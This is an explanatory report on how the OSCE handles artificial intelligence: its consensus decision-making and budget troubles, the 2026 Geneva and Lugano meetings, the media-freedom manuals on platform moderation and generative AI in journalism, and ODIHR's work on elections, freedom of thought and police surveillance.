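# The OSCE and artificial intelligence: security, media freedom and human rights work

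## What is the OSCE, and what can it do about AI?

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is an intergovernmental security organization based in Vienna. Its 57 members, which it calls participating States, span North America, Europe, Central Asia and Mongolia, and include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The OSCE has no treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) and no authority over the companies that build it. Its bodies work on AI through published guidance, election observation, training for officials, parliamentary resolutions and agreements under which governments share information.

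The OSCE grew out of the Helsinki Final Act, which the leaders of 35 states from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries signed in 1975. The Act's ten core principles for relations between states include respect for human rights alongside respect for borders and the non-use of force. The signatories deliberately chose not to make the Act a treaty. The conferences that followed developed into a permanent organization, which took its present name in 1995 and still has no founding treaty. Its decisions are politically binding commitments, which states make to one another by consensus and no court can enforce. A government that breaks one can expect little more than criticism from other governments and OSCE officials.

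The OSCE divides security into three dimensions: politico-military, economic and environmental, and human (rights and democracy). AI is relevant to all three, so several OSCE bodies work on it. Foreign ministers meet once a year as the Ministerial Council, the main decision-making body between summits, the last of which was in 2010. Ambassadors meet weekly in Vienna as the Permanent Council, and a separate Forum for Security Co-operation handles military matters and arms control. One country holds the Chairpersonship each year, leading the organization and setting its priorities. Switzerland holds it in 2026. The Secretary General, the Turkish diplomat Feridun Sinirlioğlu, runs the Secretariat.

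The OSCE also has institutions with their own mandates. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), in Warsaw, observes elections and monitors human rights. The Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors press freedom, and a High Commissioner works on issues involving national minorities. A Parliamentary Assembly of members of national parliaments makes recommendations to the governments.

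### How a proposal on AI becomes a decision

Nearly every OSCE decision needs consensus, which here means that no participating State objects. A government that objects owes nobody a reason. Suppose that one state wanted all 57 to promise to tell each other how their police forces test AI systems before using them. The proposal would go through these steps:

1. The government drafts a text and takes it to the Chairpersonship, which decides whether to spend time on it. A Chair who sees no prospect of agreement can let it rest there.
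2. Delegations negotiate the wording in one of the committees under the Permanent Council, or in the Forum for Security Co-operation if the matter is military. Any delegation can hold out until a phrase disappears.
3. The Chair puts the result to the Permanent Council. If no ambassador objects, the text becomes a decision. One objection stops it.
4. Ambassadors who want more political weight behind the text can send it up to the Ministerial Council, where the same rule applies to the ministers.
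5. If the promise costs money from the common budget, all 57 states have to agree on that budget too.

A state can also let a text through and attach a statement explaining its narrow reading. In a well-known exception to the consensus rule, the participating States agreed in 1992 that they could act without the consent of a state guilty of gross and uncorrected violations of its commitments. They used this "consensus minus one" against Yugoslavia the same year but have not used it to suspend Russia.

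The institutions avoid most of these steps. ODIHR and the Representative on Freedom of the Media decide what to publish within their mandates, and no government has to approve the text. That is why they could publish guidance on AI and free expression, and on AI in elections and policing. The Parliamentary Assembly votes by majority, and a Chairpersonship can hold a conference and publish conclusions in its own name. However, none of these texts commits a government to anything, and the states keep some influence over the people who write them because they fill the top posts by consensus. In September 2024 the terms of the Secretary General and the heads of all three institutions ran out with no agreement on successors. The posts stood empty until that December, when ministers meeting in Malta reached consensus on the new appointments (OSCE, 2024).

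### War and money

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two participating States at war and turned most of the others against Russia. The clearest loss to the OSCE as an institution was the Special Monitoring Mission, the civilian observers it had kept in Ukraine since 2014. Their mandate lapsed on 31 March 2022 because Russia would not agree to extend it. Elina Valtonen, Finland's foreign minister and the OSCE Chair in 2025, said in an OSCE press release that the war had "hampered the work of the Organization".

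The budget dispute began before the invasion and involved several states. *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the budget mainly over ODIHR's activities, while Armenia and Azerbaijan did so over OSCE work on their conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh. The United States later demanded cuts of more than 10 percent and hinted that it might leave. After 2021 the organization therefore ran on "provisional twelfths", monthly allotments of about €11.5 million based on the 2021 budget of €138.2 million. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026), a Stimson Center policy brief, argues that this hindered long-term planning and threatened core functions. The arrangement affects a new field such as AI more than an established one, because an allotment copied from the 2021 budget has no line for work that nobody had planned then.

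The states broke the deadlock on 19 March 2026 with a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9 percent below that of 2021. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff would have to go, according to the OSCE (2026) release on the agreement. The states agreed on the 2027 budget before the year began, on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, put the total at €123.2 million, a rise of 0.1 percent, according to *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti. Polyanskiy added that the drafters had heeded Russian objections and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level. He had an interest in presenting the outcome as a Russian success, but if his account is right, the institutions that have written most on AI and human rights will get no more money from the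 common budget in 2027, even if prices rise.

The remaining source is voluntary money, which governments give for particular projects outside the common budget. Kantaria recommends more of it, on condition that donors stop tying it to their own preferences. That condition is hard to meet because states pay for the projects they like. An AI project that one state would veto in the budget can go ahead if another state pays for it, but the OSCE's work on AI then follows the preferences of a few rich donors.

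### AI on the agenda, 2020 to 2026

The OSCE's ministers first took up digital technology as an economic subject. In Milan in 2018, they issued a declaration on the digital economy. Albania, which chaired the OSCE in 2020, made fighting corruption through digitalization and transparency the theme of that year's Economic and Environmental Forum, the main annual meeting of the second dimension. The ministers adopted a decision on the subject that December. Neither text is about AI. Sweden, Poland, North Macedonia, Malta and Finland then chaired the organization, and from 2022 the war in Ukraine and efforts to keep the OSCE running took up most of their time.

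Helga Schmid, a German diplomat, was Secretary General from January 2021 to September 2024. During her term, the Representative on Freedom of the Media, not her Secretariat, published the OSCE's policy manual on AI and free expression. Her successor, Sinirlioğlu, has treated AI as a diplomatic problem. At the opening of a conference in Geneva in May 2026, he spoke of a widening gap "between what technology can do and how we manage it" (OSCE, 2026) and proposed dialogue as the way to close it.

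Switzerland initiated that conference. It had made "anticipating technologies", meaning starting diplomacy before a technology has spread, a priority of its year as OSCE chair. It brought the idea from the United Nations, where in 2024, under Swiss leadership, the Security Council first recognized a link between scientific developments and international peace and security.

### The Geneva conference

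On 7 and 8 May 2026, over 200 people from 50 participating States and three partner countries met at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026), a four-page summary of the event, presents it as the first of its kind. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister and OSCE Chair, argued that anticipation had become a political necessity because AI and quantum computing were changing security faster than regulation could follow. The head of UNESCO and the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the keynote speeches. Panels then discussed quantum computing, water and energy, AI in conflict prevention, and practical uses of new technology. Exhibits in the session on practical uses included a "digital nose" that detects landmines. The session on water also covered machine learning as a way to map groundwater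 depth, so that states in a dispute over a shared resource might use the same data.

The AI panel dealt with early warning, which means spotting a conflict before it turns violent. Its main example was the Peace Navigator, an AI platform that supplies analysis for people who design, adapt and monitor peace strategies. Speakers acknowledged that AI can process more security data than any staff could read. They wanted its use to be transparent, consistent with human rights and based on legal norms, and they said humans should remain responsible for peace. A panel speaker from the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organization, also argued for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the organization's *Digital Development Unit participates in Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference on Anticipating Technologies* (2026). The Swiss summary contains no test of the platform,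 so it does not show how often such a system would have warned correctly or raised a false alarm.

A more basic doubt about using AI for early warning at the OSCE is that software can help detect trouble but can't make governments agree on a response. Analysts and field staff collect signs of trouble, and the Secretary General can bring them to the Permanent Council, but the ambassadors then have to agree on what to do. The OSCE had hundreds of observers in Ukraine in early 2022, and their mission ended because Russia did not consent to extending it, which better analysis would not have changed.

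In *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference “Anticipating Technologies”*, Britain's Tech Envoy, Sarah Spencer, said that AI can support early warning in humanitarian crises but can also amplify misinformation and widen instability. Both effects can occur in a single system, since a program that reads public reports for signs of conflict will also read fabricated ones.

The Swiss closed with ten recommendations, five for governments and five for the OSCE's staff and institutions. They said governments should build national capacity to anticipate developments in AI and quantum computing, talk more with scientists and companies, use Geneva's science-diplomacy bodies to coordinate, and keep new technology within international law and human rights. The fifth and most far-reaching recommendation for governments is to "build a coherent OSCE approach on emerging technologies", covering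 security, energy and critical infrastructure. It has no deadline and no assigned drafter. Because it appears in the host's summary rather than in a decision of the participating States, it commits none of the 50 that attended. To become a decision, it would have to start at the first of the steps described above.

The Swiss recommended that the staff have more scientific expertise in early warning and "dedicated OSCE capacities" on emerging technologies, including data analysis, across all three dimensions. The recommendations came seven weeks after a budget that led to more than 100 people losing their jobs. Without voluntary contributions, the OSCE would probably struggle to fill the new posts.

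### Lugano

The Economic and Environmental Forum opened in Prague on 10 September 2026 on the subject of anticipating technologies and science diplomacy (OSCE, 2026). The Ministerial Council followed in Lugano on 3 and 4 December. Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) lists an agreement on anticipating the security implications of emerging technologies among those reached in Lugano, along with others on managing risk in wartime and preventing torture. The article does not specify whether all 57 states adopted it, as an OSCE commitment requires, or a smaller group signed a statement. In either case, the agreement concerns emerging technologies in general.

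The Ministerial Council has no known decision devoted to AI. At the Vienna meeting, a year before Lugano, the ministers adopted three texts (OSCE, 2025). One closed down the OSCE's old mediation format for Nagorno-Karabakh, one scheduled the next meeting, and the third was a general final document.

Lugano also failed at a more basic task, choosing a Chair for 2027. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had all offered to take the post, and in mid-November Switzerland proposed a package covering three years, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026). The Swiss government claimed that a large majority supported the package, but the consensus rule meant that a majority was not enough. The American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend the meeting. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary, warned that without a Chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee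 meetings, no decisions and no special representatives, according to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). Talks were to continue in Vienna the following week, according to Ziegler's *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (2026). If they failed, the OSCE would enter January with an agreed budget but nobody to convene the states. ODIHR and the media Representative could probably go on publishing about AI, but there would be no meeting at which states could consider a government's proposal.

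### Beside the Council of Europe, the EU and the UN

Other organizations have gone further in law. The table sets their main instruments on AI beside what the OSCE can offer.

| Instrument | Legal force | Reach | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE decision | Political promise that no court enforces | 57 participating States, Russia and the United States among them | Within the OSCE's remit |
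| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024) | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Council of Europe members and other states that join | Leaves out national defence |
| EU AI Act (in force since August 2024, with duties phased in) | Law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | 27 member states and companies that sell into them | Leaves out systems solely for military, defence or national security use |
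| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI (since 2024) | Recommendations, for which a majority is enough | 193 member states | Separate resolutions on civilian and military AI |

The OSCE offers no direct remedy to a person harmed by an AI system, whereas EU law gives regulators rules to enforce. The OSCE has an opening in defence, which the two European instruments do not cover, and with states that belong to neither the EU nor the Council of Europe. These include the five Central Asian states and Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022. The UN includes all these states, but it has no counterpart to the OSCE's weekly meeting of ambassadors on European security. The organizations are in regular contact, but little of it concerns AI. Besides the Geneva panel, Sinirlioğlu addressed the Council of Europe's ministers' deputies in Strasbourg on 1 July 2026 about multilateral co-operation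 in general, according to OSCE (2026).

Supporters of the wide membership argue that it is more dangerous for governments to misread adversaries than friends, so a forum of friends cannot do this work. Cassis called the OSCE "a space where adversaries can speak". Kantaria opposes suspending any state for the same reason and would rather make procedures flexible enough to work despite a veto. The OSCE's record counts against their argument. *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Liechtenstein, 2025) described institutional paralysis, with neither a budget nor a Chair for 2027 in sight. A year later there was a budget but still no Chair. Adversaries can speak in Vienna, but at Lugano the Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, used a side event to say that several Western countries had never taken their Helsinki commitments seriously.

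The two budgets of 2026 suggest which AI proposals could still win consensus. The United States got the cut it wanted and, according to Russia's ambassador, Russia also secured a freeze on the human rights institutions. A text on AI that asked governments to exchange information, at little cost and without inspections, might pass on similar terms. One that had ODIHR examine police algorithms would probably meet the same Russian objection that held up the budget for years.

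## What does the OSCE advise on AI, free expression and journalism?

Most of the OSCE's advice on AI and speech comes from the Representative on Freedom of the Media, who can publish without the states' consent. In 2019, under the French politician Harlem Désir, the Representative's office began a project called Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression (SAIFE). It concentrated on automated content moderation and content curation, according to the OSCE's *Healthy Online Information Spaces and Artificial Intelligence*. After an online event in July 2020, the office asked outsiders for feedback (OSCE, 2020). The office published one policy manual in January 2022 and another in October 2025.

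Neither manual is an agreed OSCE position. The OSCE's *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2021) includes a disclaimer that the organization does not necessarily endorse the views in it. The second manual gives the views of Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues (2025).

### How moderation and curation restrict speech

Content moderation begins with a platform's own rules. Software compares each upload with a database of banned files, or estimates from the words and images whether the post breaks a rule. The platform may then delete the post, show it to fewer people, stop it earning money or suspend the account. Mistakes are common because a filter that detects violent scenes cannot easily distinguish propaganda from reporting. For example, social media platforms removed BBC posts with footage of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Schiffrin and colleagues add that automated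 tools often have high error rates, and that the errors affect marginalized groups most. Platforms remove only a small share of all content, but journalists who know which subjects trigger removal may start to avoid those subjects.

Content curation determines how many people see a post that remains online. Platforms mostly rank posts by expected attention, measured in clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. A study of Facebook's news feed over ten years found that changes to the algorithm reduced engagement with news on politics and world affairs but not with lifestyle and sport. In a simulation of TikTok, the app recommended little news even to users who had signalled an interest in it. Schiffrin and colleagues regard ranking as a greater power than deletion, because a right to appeal against deletion doesn't help an article that the platform shows to nobody.

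### The 2022 manual

The first manual took two years and drew on more than 120 experts, according to the OSCE's *Safeguarding freedom of expression in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022). The OSCE's partner was the digital rights organization Access Now. Teresa Ribeiro, the Representative at the time, argued that the work was relevant to security because the way platforms select and remove information affects peace and stability.

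The OSCE's main recommendation is for states to bring online information spaces into line with human rights standards through transparency, accountability and public oversight. For a filter that removes terrorist videos, this could mean publishing its error rate, giving users an effective way to appeal and letting outsiders audit it.

The manual applies these principles to four areas. The first is security threats, such as terrorist and extremist content, where the case for removal is strongest because much of the material is illegal. But a news report on an attack may contain the same footage as the attackers' propaganda. The second, hate speech, is harder because some of it is harmful but legal, and a biased filter can silence the people it is meant to protect, for instance by mistaking a quoted insult for abuse.

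The other two areas, media pluralism and surveillance-based advertising, concern curation. Platforms collect data on their users so that advertisers can target them, and they earn more the longer people stay. That gives them a reason to favor posts that hold attention over less gripping news. Transparency about ranking would expose this incentive without removing it, and the second manual tries to address that weakness.

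### What changed by 2025

The office began a successor project, SAIFE Renewed, in January 2024, and the OSCE's *Towards Healthy Online Information Spaces* lists it as ongoing. By then, ChatGPT had appeared, ten months after the first manual, and there was little patience left for voluntary promises by platforms. Radsch's *Workshop on Big Tech and Media Freedom* reports that participants at a 2024 workshop in Sarajevo wanted to add competition law and industrial policy to the usual human rights arguments. One participant admitted that media groups often "don't know the language" of industrial policy.

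The second manual, *Safeguarding Media Freedom in the Age of Big Tech Platforms and AI*, followed on 22 October 2025. The office produced it with the Forum on Information and Democracy, according to the OSCE's *Promoting availability and accessibility of public interest journalism* (2025). More than 150 experts took part, and a public consultation drew over 30 submissions from 16 countries and international actors. The researchers also interviewed platforms.

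While the first manual covered how platforms should use AI on other people's speech, the second covers why so few companies have that power and what states could do to reduce it. It therefore deals with taxes, copyright, competition law and public investment as well as moderation, and groups its measures under visibility (whether people see journalism), viability (whether it makes money) and vigilance (whether journalists are safe).

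Schiffrin and colleagues argue that a handful of social media, search and AI companies control access to news. They cite a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which 29 percent of respondents reached online news through social media, 25 percent through search and 22 percent by going directly to a website or app. The companies also stand between publishers and advertisers, and supply much of the cloud storage and AI software that newsrooms use. "Control" is a strong word given the share of readers who still go directly to publishers, but an outlet that loses its place in search and social feeds loses its route to about half the audience and usually can't find out why.

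### Generative AI and journalism

A traditional search engine sends readers to a publisher's site, where the publisher can show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. An AI search tool uses the article to answer the question directly. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on a link and more likely to end their session. Schiffrin and colleagues, citing a newspaper report, say news sites have lost up to 50 percent of their traffic. That is an upper limit, so it doesn't show what a typical outlet lost.

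AI tools can also damage an outlet's reputation by attributing errors to it. The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 about a misleading AI-generated headline.

Some publishers sell their articles to AI companies. OpenAI had agreements with 34 publishers when the manual went to press, but most such deals involve large publishers or big markets, and the terms are secret. Danish publishers formed a collective so that small outlets would not be left out. Its talks with OpenAI failed, and it asked for mediation under Danish copyright law.

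The authors want states to give publishers three enforceable rights:

- to know whether and how an AI company has used their work
- to decide whether a commercial system may use it, and to withdraw consent later
- to receive fair payment.

The other two depend on the right to know, because a publisher can hardly refuse or charge for a use it cannot detect. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a small newspaper may not be able to tell from the summary whether its articles are included.

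Outlets in small languages have the weakest position. AI companies may not license content in languages with few speakers, and platforms invest less in moderating those languages. Recommendation systems may also favour a few large national outlets, so people may never see a minority-language newsroom's work even if the state funds it. The OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities addressed minorities' access to media in the 2019 Tallinn Guidelines on National Minorities and the Media in the Digital Age.

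The manual's most speculative claim is that chatbots create "audiences of one", each receiving different answers, and so erode the shared facts that public debate needs. The authors acknowledge that research on this is limited. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, only 5 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, used generative AI for news. The authors also review the older fear that social media trap people in "filter bubbles" and judge it probably overblown, which is another reason for caution about the chatbot claim.

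### Who would decide what AI search must show?

If a state required AI search tools to give prominence to public-interest news, a chatbot answering a question about why a local hospital is closing would have to draw on qualifying news sources and link to them ahead of other pages.

The law would first have to define what qualifies. One option is to assess individual articles, but software struggles to measure fairness or objectivity, especially in small languages, and a state that rewards articles for their quality comes close to censorship. The other is to approve publishers that follow professional standards. Limiting approval to public broadcasters would be simple, but it would exclude good private outlets and, where the government controls the broadcaster, amplify the government's messages.

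Schiffrin and colleagues would leave the choice of publishers to independent self-regulatory bodies, such as press councils, rather than to the state or the AI company. They would accept more than one standard, so if a political faction has taken control of the press council, an outlet could instead point to its membership of an independent international network or its published editorial policy. An independent regulator would enforce the duty, subject to court review.

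Applying would have to be cheap and simple enough for a local newsroom or a single journalist. The public should be able to see who was accepted or refused and why, and a refused outlet should be able to appeal. The recommendations also call for data on how the system weighs its criteria and which outlets benefit. For generative AI, they call for links to the original sources by default, measures to ensure a plurality of sources, and a quick way for outlets to complain about errors that harm their reputation.

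The manual's example of abuse is a Russian law introduced in 2017. It made news aggregators such as Yandex News liable for spreading "fake news" but exempted links to state-registered media, so it was safest for them to show registered outlets. A government could do the same with AI search by controlling the register and punishing companies for errors drawn from unregistered sources. The effect could be stronger than in a list of links, because a chatbot gives one answer and the user doesn't see which sources were left out.

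The paper therefore recommends allowing prominence duties only where the rule of law is strong, with safeguards that could withstand a later government with worse intentions. But no outside body certifies that a country meets this condition. A government that plans to abuse the duty will say that its institutions are independent, and the Representative can do little more than object.

For wider use, the manual recommends measures that don't need a list of approved publishers. Platforms would have to disclose how they rank content and let users choose between ranking systems, including ones built by other companies. These measures are much harder to abuse, but the manual says user choice alone is unlikely to do enough for pluralism, and many people would probably keep the default.

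### The objections

Press-freedom advocates disagree about prominence duties. Some fear state capture, while others think the duties would give platforms even more power. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law, shows the second problem. With some exceptions, large platforms must give media outlets 24 hours to respond before removing their content. Outlets declare their own independence, but platforms can reject the declaration, and critics doubt that platforms have the expertise or incentive to judge it well. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a certification standard that the law recognizes, relies partly on paid certification, which may deter small outlets.

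Schiffrin and colleagues accept much of this. They present prominence duties as a short-term measure and want states to invest in alternatives outside the big companies' control, such as open-source recommendation systems and shared cloud services. They also suggest that states consider breaking up companies that combine advertising, distribution and hosting. These measures could plausibly reduce dependence on the big companies, but they would take years, and a prominence duty could increase that dependence in the meantime.

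Platforms dispute that news matters much to their business. TikTok told Australian regulators that it was an entertainment platform and not a "go to place for news". Google tested removing news from some users' search results in eight EU countries and reported no measurable effect on its advertising revenue. The authors reply that platforms play down the value of journalism, and cite studies that estimate it to be much higher. Publishers' associations commissioned or published some of those estimates, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google's test also doesn't show whether people would keep using its search engine if it went years without news.

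### Making platforms pay

The manual's strongest evidence on payment comes from places that have already tried it.

| Place | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bargaining code from 2021, with mandatory terms for platforms that refuse to make deals | About 30 deals covering some 100 outlets; Meta did not renew in 2024 and Google cut its payments |
| Canada | Online News Act, with arbitration if talks fail | Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram; Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year |
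| California | Five-year deal with Google in place of a law | The state cut its contribution within a year, and Google then reduced its own |
| Austria | 5 percent tax on digital advertising by large companies | €124.1 million in 2024, of which about €20 million went to a media fund |

Bargaining codes can work for a time. Radsch cites evidence that Australian outlets hired more journalists and that smaller outlets benefited too. But a platform that must pay to carry news can avoid paying by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. Schiffrin and colleagues therefore discuss combining payment with a duty to carry news, although they call such duties contested.

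They are firmer in recommending a digital tax, with part of the revenue reserved for independent media. A tax on advertising has a clear advantage, since a company gains nothing by blocking news. But the money passes through the state. They recommend that independent bodies distribute it under published criteria, but a government that can appoint those bodies could still reward friendly newspapers. The United States also resists such taxes and could block any OSCE commitment to them under the consensus rule.

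### Online violence, spyware and disinformation

The manual's third heading covers harassment, threats, stalking, smear campaigns and the publication of private information. With generative AI, an abuser can produce a fake sexual image of a journalist, imitate her voice or flood her accounts with messages in far less time than before. Women journalists face particular risks, and the Representative's office has treated online attacks on them as a threat to media freedom since 2015.

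Most platforms ban such abuse but leave the target to block accounts and file reports, even though automated accounts can send more messages than a journalist could report one by one. Few platforms offer journalists special protection, and some may classify them as public figures, which raises the threshold for action. Meta weakened its protections in January 2025, when it limited automatic moderation to violations it considers more severe and left the rest to user reports.

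Schiffrin and colleagues propose a "journalist safety mode" with stronger account security, real-time risk assessment, and helplines with regional staff. Platforms would have to involve journalists in designing these tools and submit to independent audits that examine the risks to women. States should apply criminal law to online violence, including gender-based abuse, without creating offences that they could use against the press. AI language software could also help by detecting abuse before the target reads it, but it would make the same kinds of errors that already affect moderation.

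Safety is the only part of the manual based on a specific promise by all the participating States. In 2018 the Ministerial Council committed them to protecting journalists and recognized the distinct risks to women, particularly online. In 2023 a smaller group of 45 states pledged to press platforms on the rights of women journalists. Several have since criminalized sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

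The manual classes spyware as online violence but gives it much less space. Governments have used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to break into the phones of journalists who criticized them. Blocking and reporting tools are useless against spyware, so protection has to come from law. The European Media Freedom Act requires a judge or independent body to authorize surveillance that could expose a journalist's sources, but it allows exceptions in urgent cases, which it does not define well. A government determined to find the source of a leak could try to use these exceptions.

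The office has also published a paper that treats AI and disinformation as a problem for governments to tackle together. The 2025 manual's recommendations are mostly indirect: states should help cut off advertising income from disinformation and make reliable reporting easier to find. This is slower than banning false statements, but Russia's aggregator law shows how a ban can harm independent news. Platforms have shown they can change their rankings when they want to. Several promoted authoritative sources during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some did so again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though often without explaining how they chose the sources.

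### Have states followed the advice?

The laws that the 2025 manual analyses in most detail date from 2020 to 2024, so they show what states had already tried and cannot show that the manual influenced anyone. It will also be hard to credit later laws to the manual, because many of its measures come from EU rules that member states must apply anyway and that candidate countries are copying. The manual raises concerns about some of that copying, particularly in the Western Balkans, where a politically controlled regulator could use rules written for the EU against independent media.

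The European Federation of Journalists' *OSCE toolkit on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* publicized the SAIFE materials. The governments of Switzerland, Finland, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Ireland and Sweden helped pay for the second manual. Its warnings about captured regulators and state-controlled media are aimed mainly at governments other than these eight European democracies.

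## How does the OSCE deal with AI in elections, policing and border control?

About €6.5 million of the €16.2 million that ODIHR gets from the common budget goes to elections, more than to any other part of its work, according to its annual report for 2025, *Democracy and Human Rights in the OSCE* (2026). ODIHR's election observers now come across AI in online campaigning.

ODIHR first visits a country to assess what kind of observation the election needs. For Poland's presidential election in May 2025 it chose a limited mission, which suits countries where the concerns are more about the campaign, the media and the handling of disputes than about the polling stations. Observers study the election law, the work of the election commissions, the tone of the campaign online and offline, and any misuse of public resources. ODIHR then publishes its findings and recommendations, and sometimes returns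 to help the state act on them. In 2025 it observed 13 elections with 1,113 observers and made 318 recommendations.

### AI in election campaigns

ODIHR assesses online campaigning as part of the whole election. If a fake recording of a candidate spread three days before a vote, observers would ask whether election law covers such material, who paid to promote it and whether anyone used voters' personal data to target it. They would also check whether the authorities had a working contact at the platform and whether voters had learned to doubt such clips. Most of these questions concern the state's preparation, so observers can answer them without proving who made the recording.

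At elections in 2024 and 2025, ODIHR found widespread attempts to manipulate what voters saw online. These attempts used coordinated networks, automated accounts and, increasingly, AI-generated content to promote candidates and discredit their opponents. ODIHR's summary doesn't list the countries or the number of cases, so it doesn't show how fast the use of AI is growing or whether it changed any result.

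The observers found that many parties, civil society groups and media outlets could not respond to sustained attacks, and that few people knew which authority was responsible. Because platforms often operate from another country, it was unclear who could enforce the rules. Some platforms published their risk assessments too late to be of much use to outsiders. Countries coped better where the authorities had warned people early about cyber threats and worked with civil society.

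ODIHR also reviews voting technology, which raises separate questions from AI in campaigns. In June 2025, it published an opinion on how Estonia regulates internet voting.

### The right to think freely

ODIHR's main text on AI, the policy brief *Think Again* (October 2025), is about manipulation in general. It argues that AI threatens freedom of thought, a right that courts have seldom had to define. ODIHR launched the brief at its yearly human rights conference in Warsaw, according to ODIHR's *New publication on freedom of thought launched as challenges multiply*.

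The legal argument depends on the difference between thought and expression. States may restrict expression, for example to protect public safety or other people's rights, but they may not restrict thought at all, even in an emergency. So if an AI system violates freedom of thought, a government can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

ODIHR bases its account of the right to freedom of thought on a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. People may keep their thoughts private, and nobody may alter those thoughts by impermissible means or punish people for what they think or seem to think. States must also create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information.

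The ban on altering thoughts is the hardest part to apply, because teachers, advertisers and friends alter people's thoughts all the time. Shaheed proposed looking at consent, concealment, the imbalance of power and harm. For example, a political party uses ordinary persuasion if its chatbot carries the party's name and answers questions about its tax plans. If its chatbot instead poses as a neighbour in a local chat group and uses data about a voter's debts to frighten her, the party is hiding its purpose, acting without her consent and exploiting information she doesn't know it has.

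Most real systems fall between the two. Social media users accept the terms of service, but they can't see how the platform ranks posts, and leaving may cut them off from colleagues or clubs. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a 2023 case about Meta. It held that users of a dominant platform can still validly consent to the use of their data, but the company has to prove that they consented freely.

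Beyond social media, ODIHR warns that students may let generative AI do the thinking they are supposed to learn to do, and that companion chatbots can harm people with mental health problems. A permanent online record may also make it harder for people to change their views, because others can hold old posts against them. ODIHR is most worried about neurotechnology, devices that record or influence brain activity. Companies could use AI to infer what people think or feel from brain data, and consumer devices face weaker rules than medical ones.

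The evidence for these warnings is uneven. ODIHR relies on press reports about research from MIT and Microsoft for its claim that AI weakens critical thinking. It also asks where absolute protection should begin, but leaves the question open. If ranking a news feed violated an absolute right, states would have to ban much of the internet as it now works, but if it doesn't, the ordinary right to privacy, which allows exceptions, may be enough. ODIHR recommends more research and guidance from UN human rights bodies.

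ODIHR's most practical recommendation is that governments assess how AI systems affect human rights, including freedom of thought, throughout the systems' life. An education ministry could do this before buying a chatbot for schools. The recommendations, none of which has a deadline, also include human rights training for the people who build and buy AI, new school curricula, better data on AI's effects, and public debate that includes the option of not using AI.

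### Facial recognition at a protest

*Think Again* does not cover surveillance, borders or military AI. ODIHR's reviews of individual laws show its approach to surveillance more clearly. Its *Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025), on airline passenger data, sets out the usual human rights tests. An interference with privacy must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. People must also have an effective remedy if the authorities misuse their data.

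Suppose police want to scan 20,000 people at a peaceful march to find five suspects in violent crimes. The software would turn each face into a set of numbers and compare it with a watchlist. A general power to keep order would hardly be a sufficient legal basis. The law would have to say clearly enough who may use the system, for which crimes, and how long the police may keep the data that marchers could know the rules in advance.

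Finding suspects is a legitimate aim, but the police would need a reason to believe that the five suspects were at the march. They would also have to explain why officers with photographs could not find them. Proportionality would be harder to show, because the system would scan 19,995 people the police weren't looking for, at an event that reveals their political opinions. The police would have to check whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups and whether the watchlist reflects bias. Anyone they stopped by mistake would need to be able to find out why, have the data deleted and challenge the decision.

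On these facts the scan would probably fail. The case would be harder to decide if police had evidence that one named person planned to attack the march and the system immediately deleted every face that didn't match. Even then, some people might stay at home. ODIHR cites research which found that after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance, people avoided Wikipedia topics they thought might attract official attention.

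The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with some exceptions that require a fundamental rights assessment. In OSCE countries outside the EU, protesters depend more on national law and on whether they may cover their faces. Cyprus, an EU member, banned face coverings at assemblies in July 2025. After an urgent legal opinion from ODIHR, lawmakers received draft amendments that would lift the ban, but parliament had not yet adopted them when ODIHR published its annual report. The opinion concerned freedom of assembly, but lifting the ban would also let protesters use one of the few defences they have against facial recognition.

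### Predictive policing and training

AI that predicts where crime will happen can make existing police bias worse. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers patrol one more and so record more offences there. A program that learns from these records will send more patrols to that district. The officers will then find more crime, and their reports will seem to confirm the prediction. ODIHR, citing the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that this can lead to excessive policing of neighbourhoods where minorities live. The AI Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, but police may use AI to support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime.

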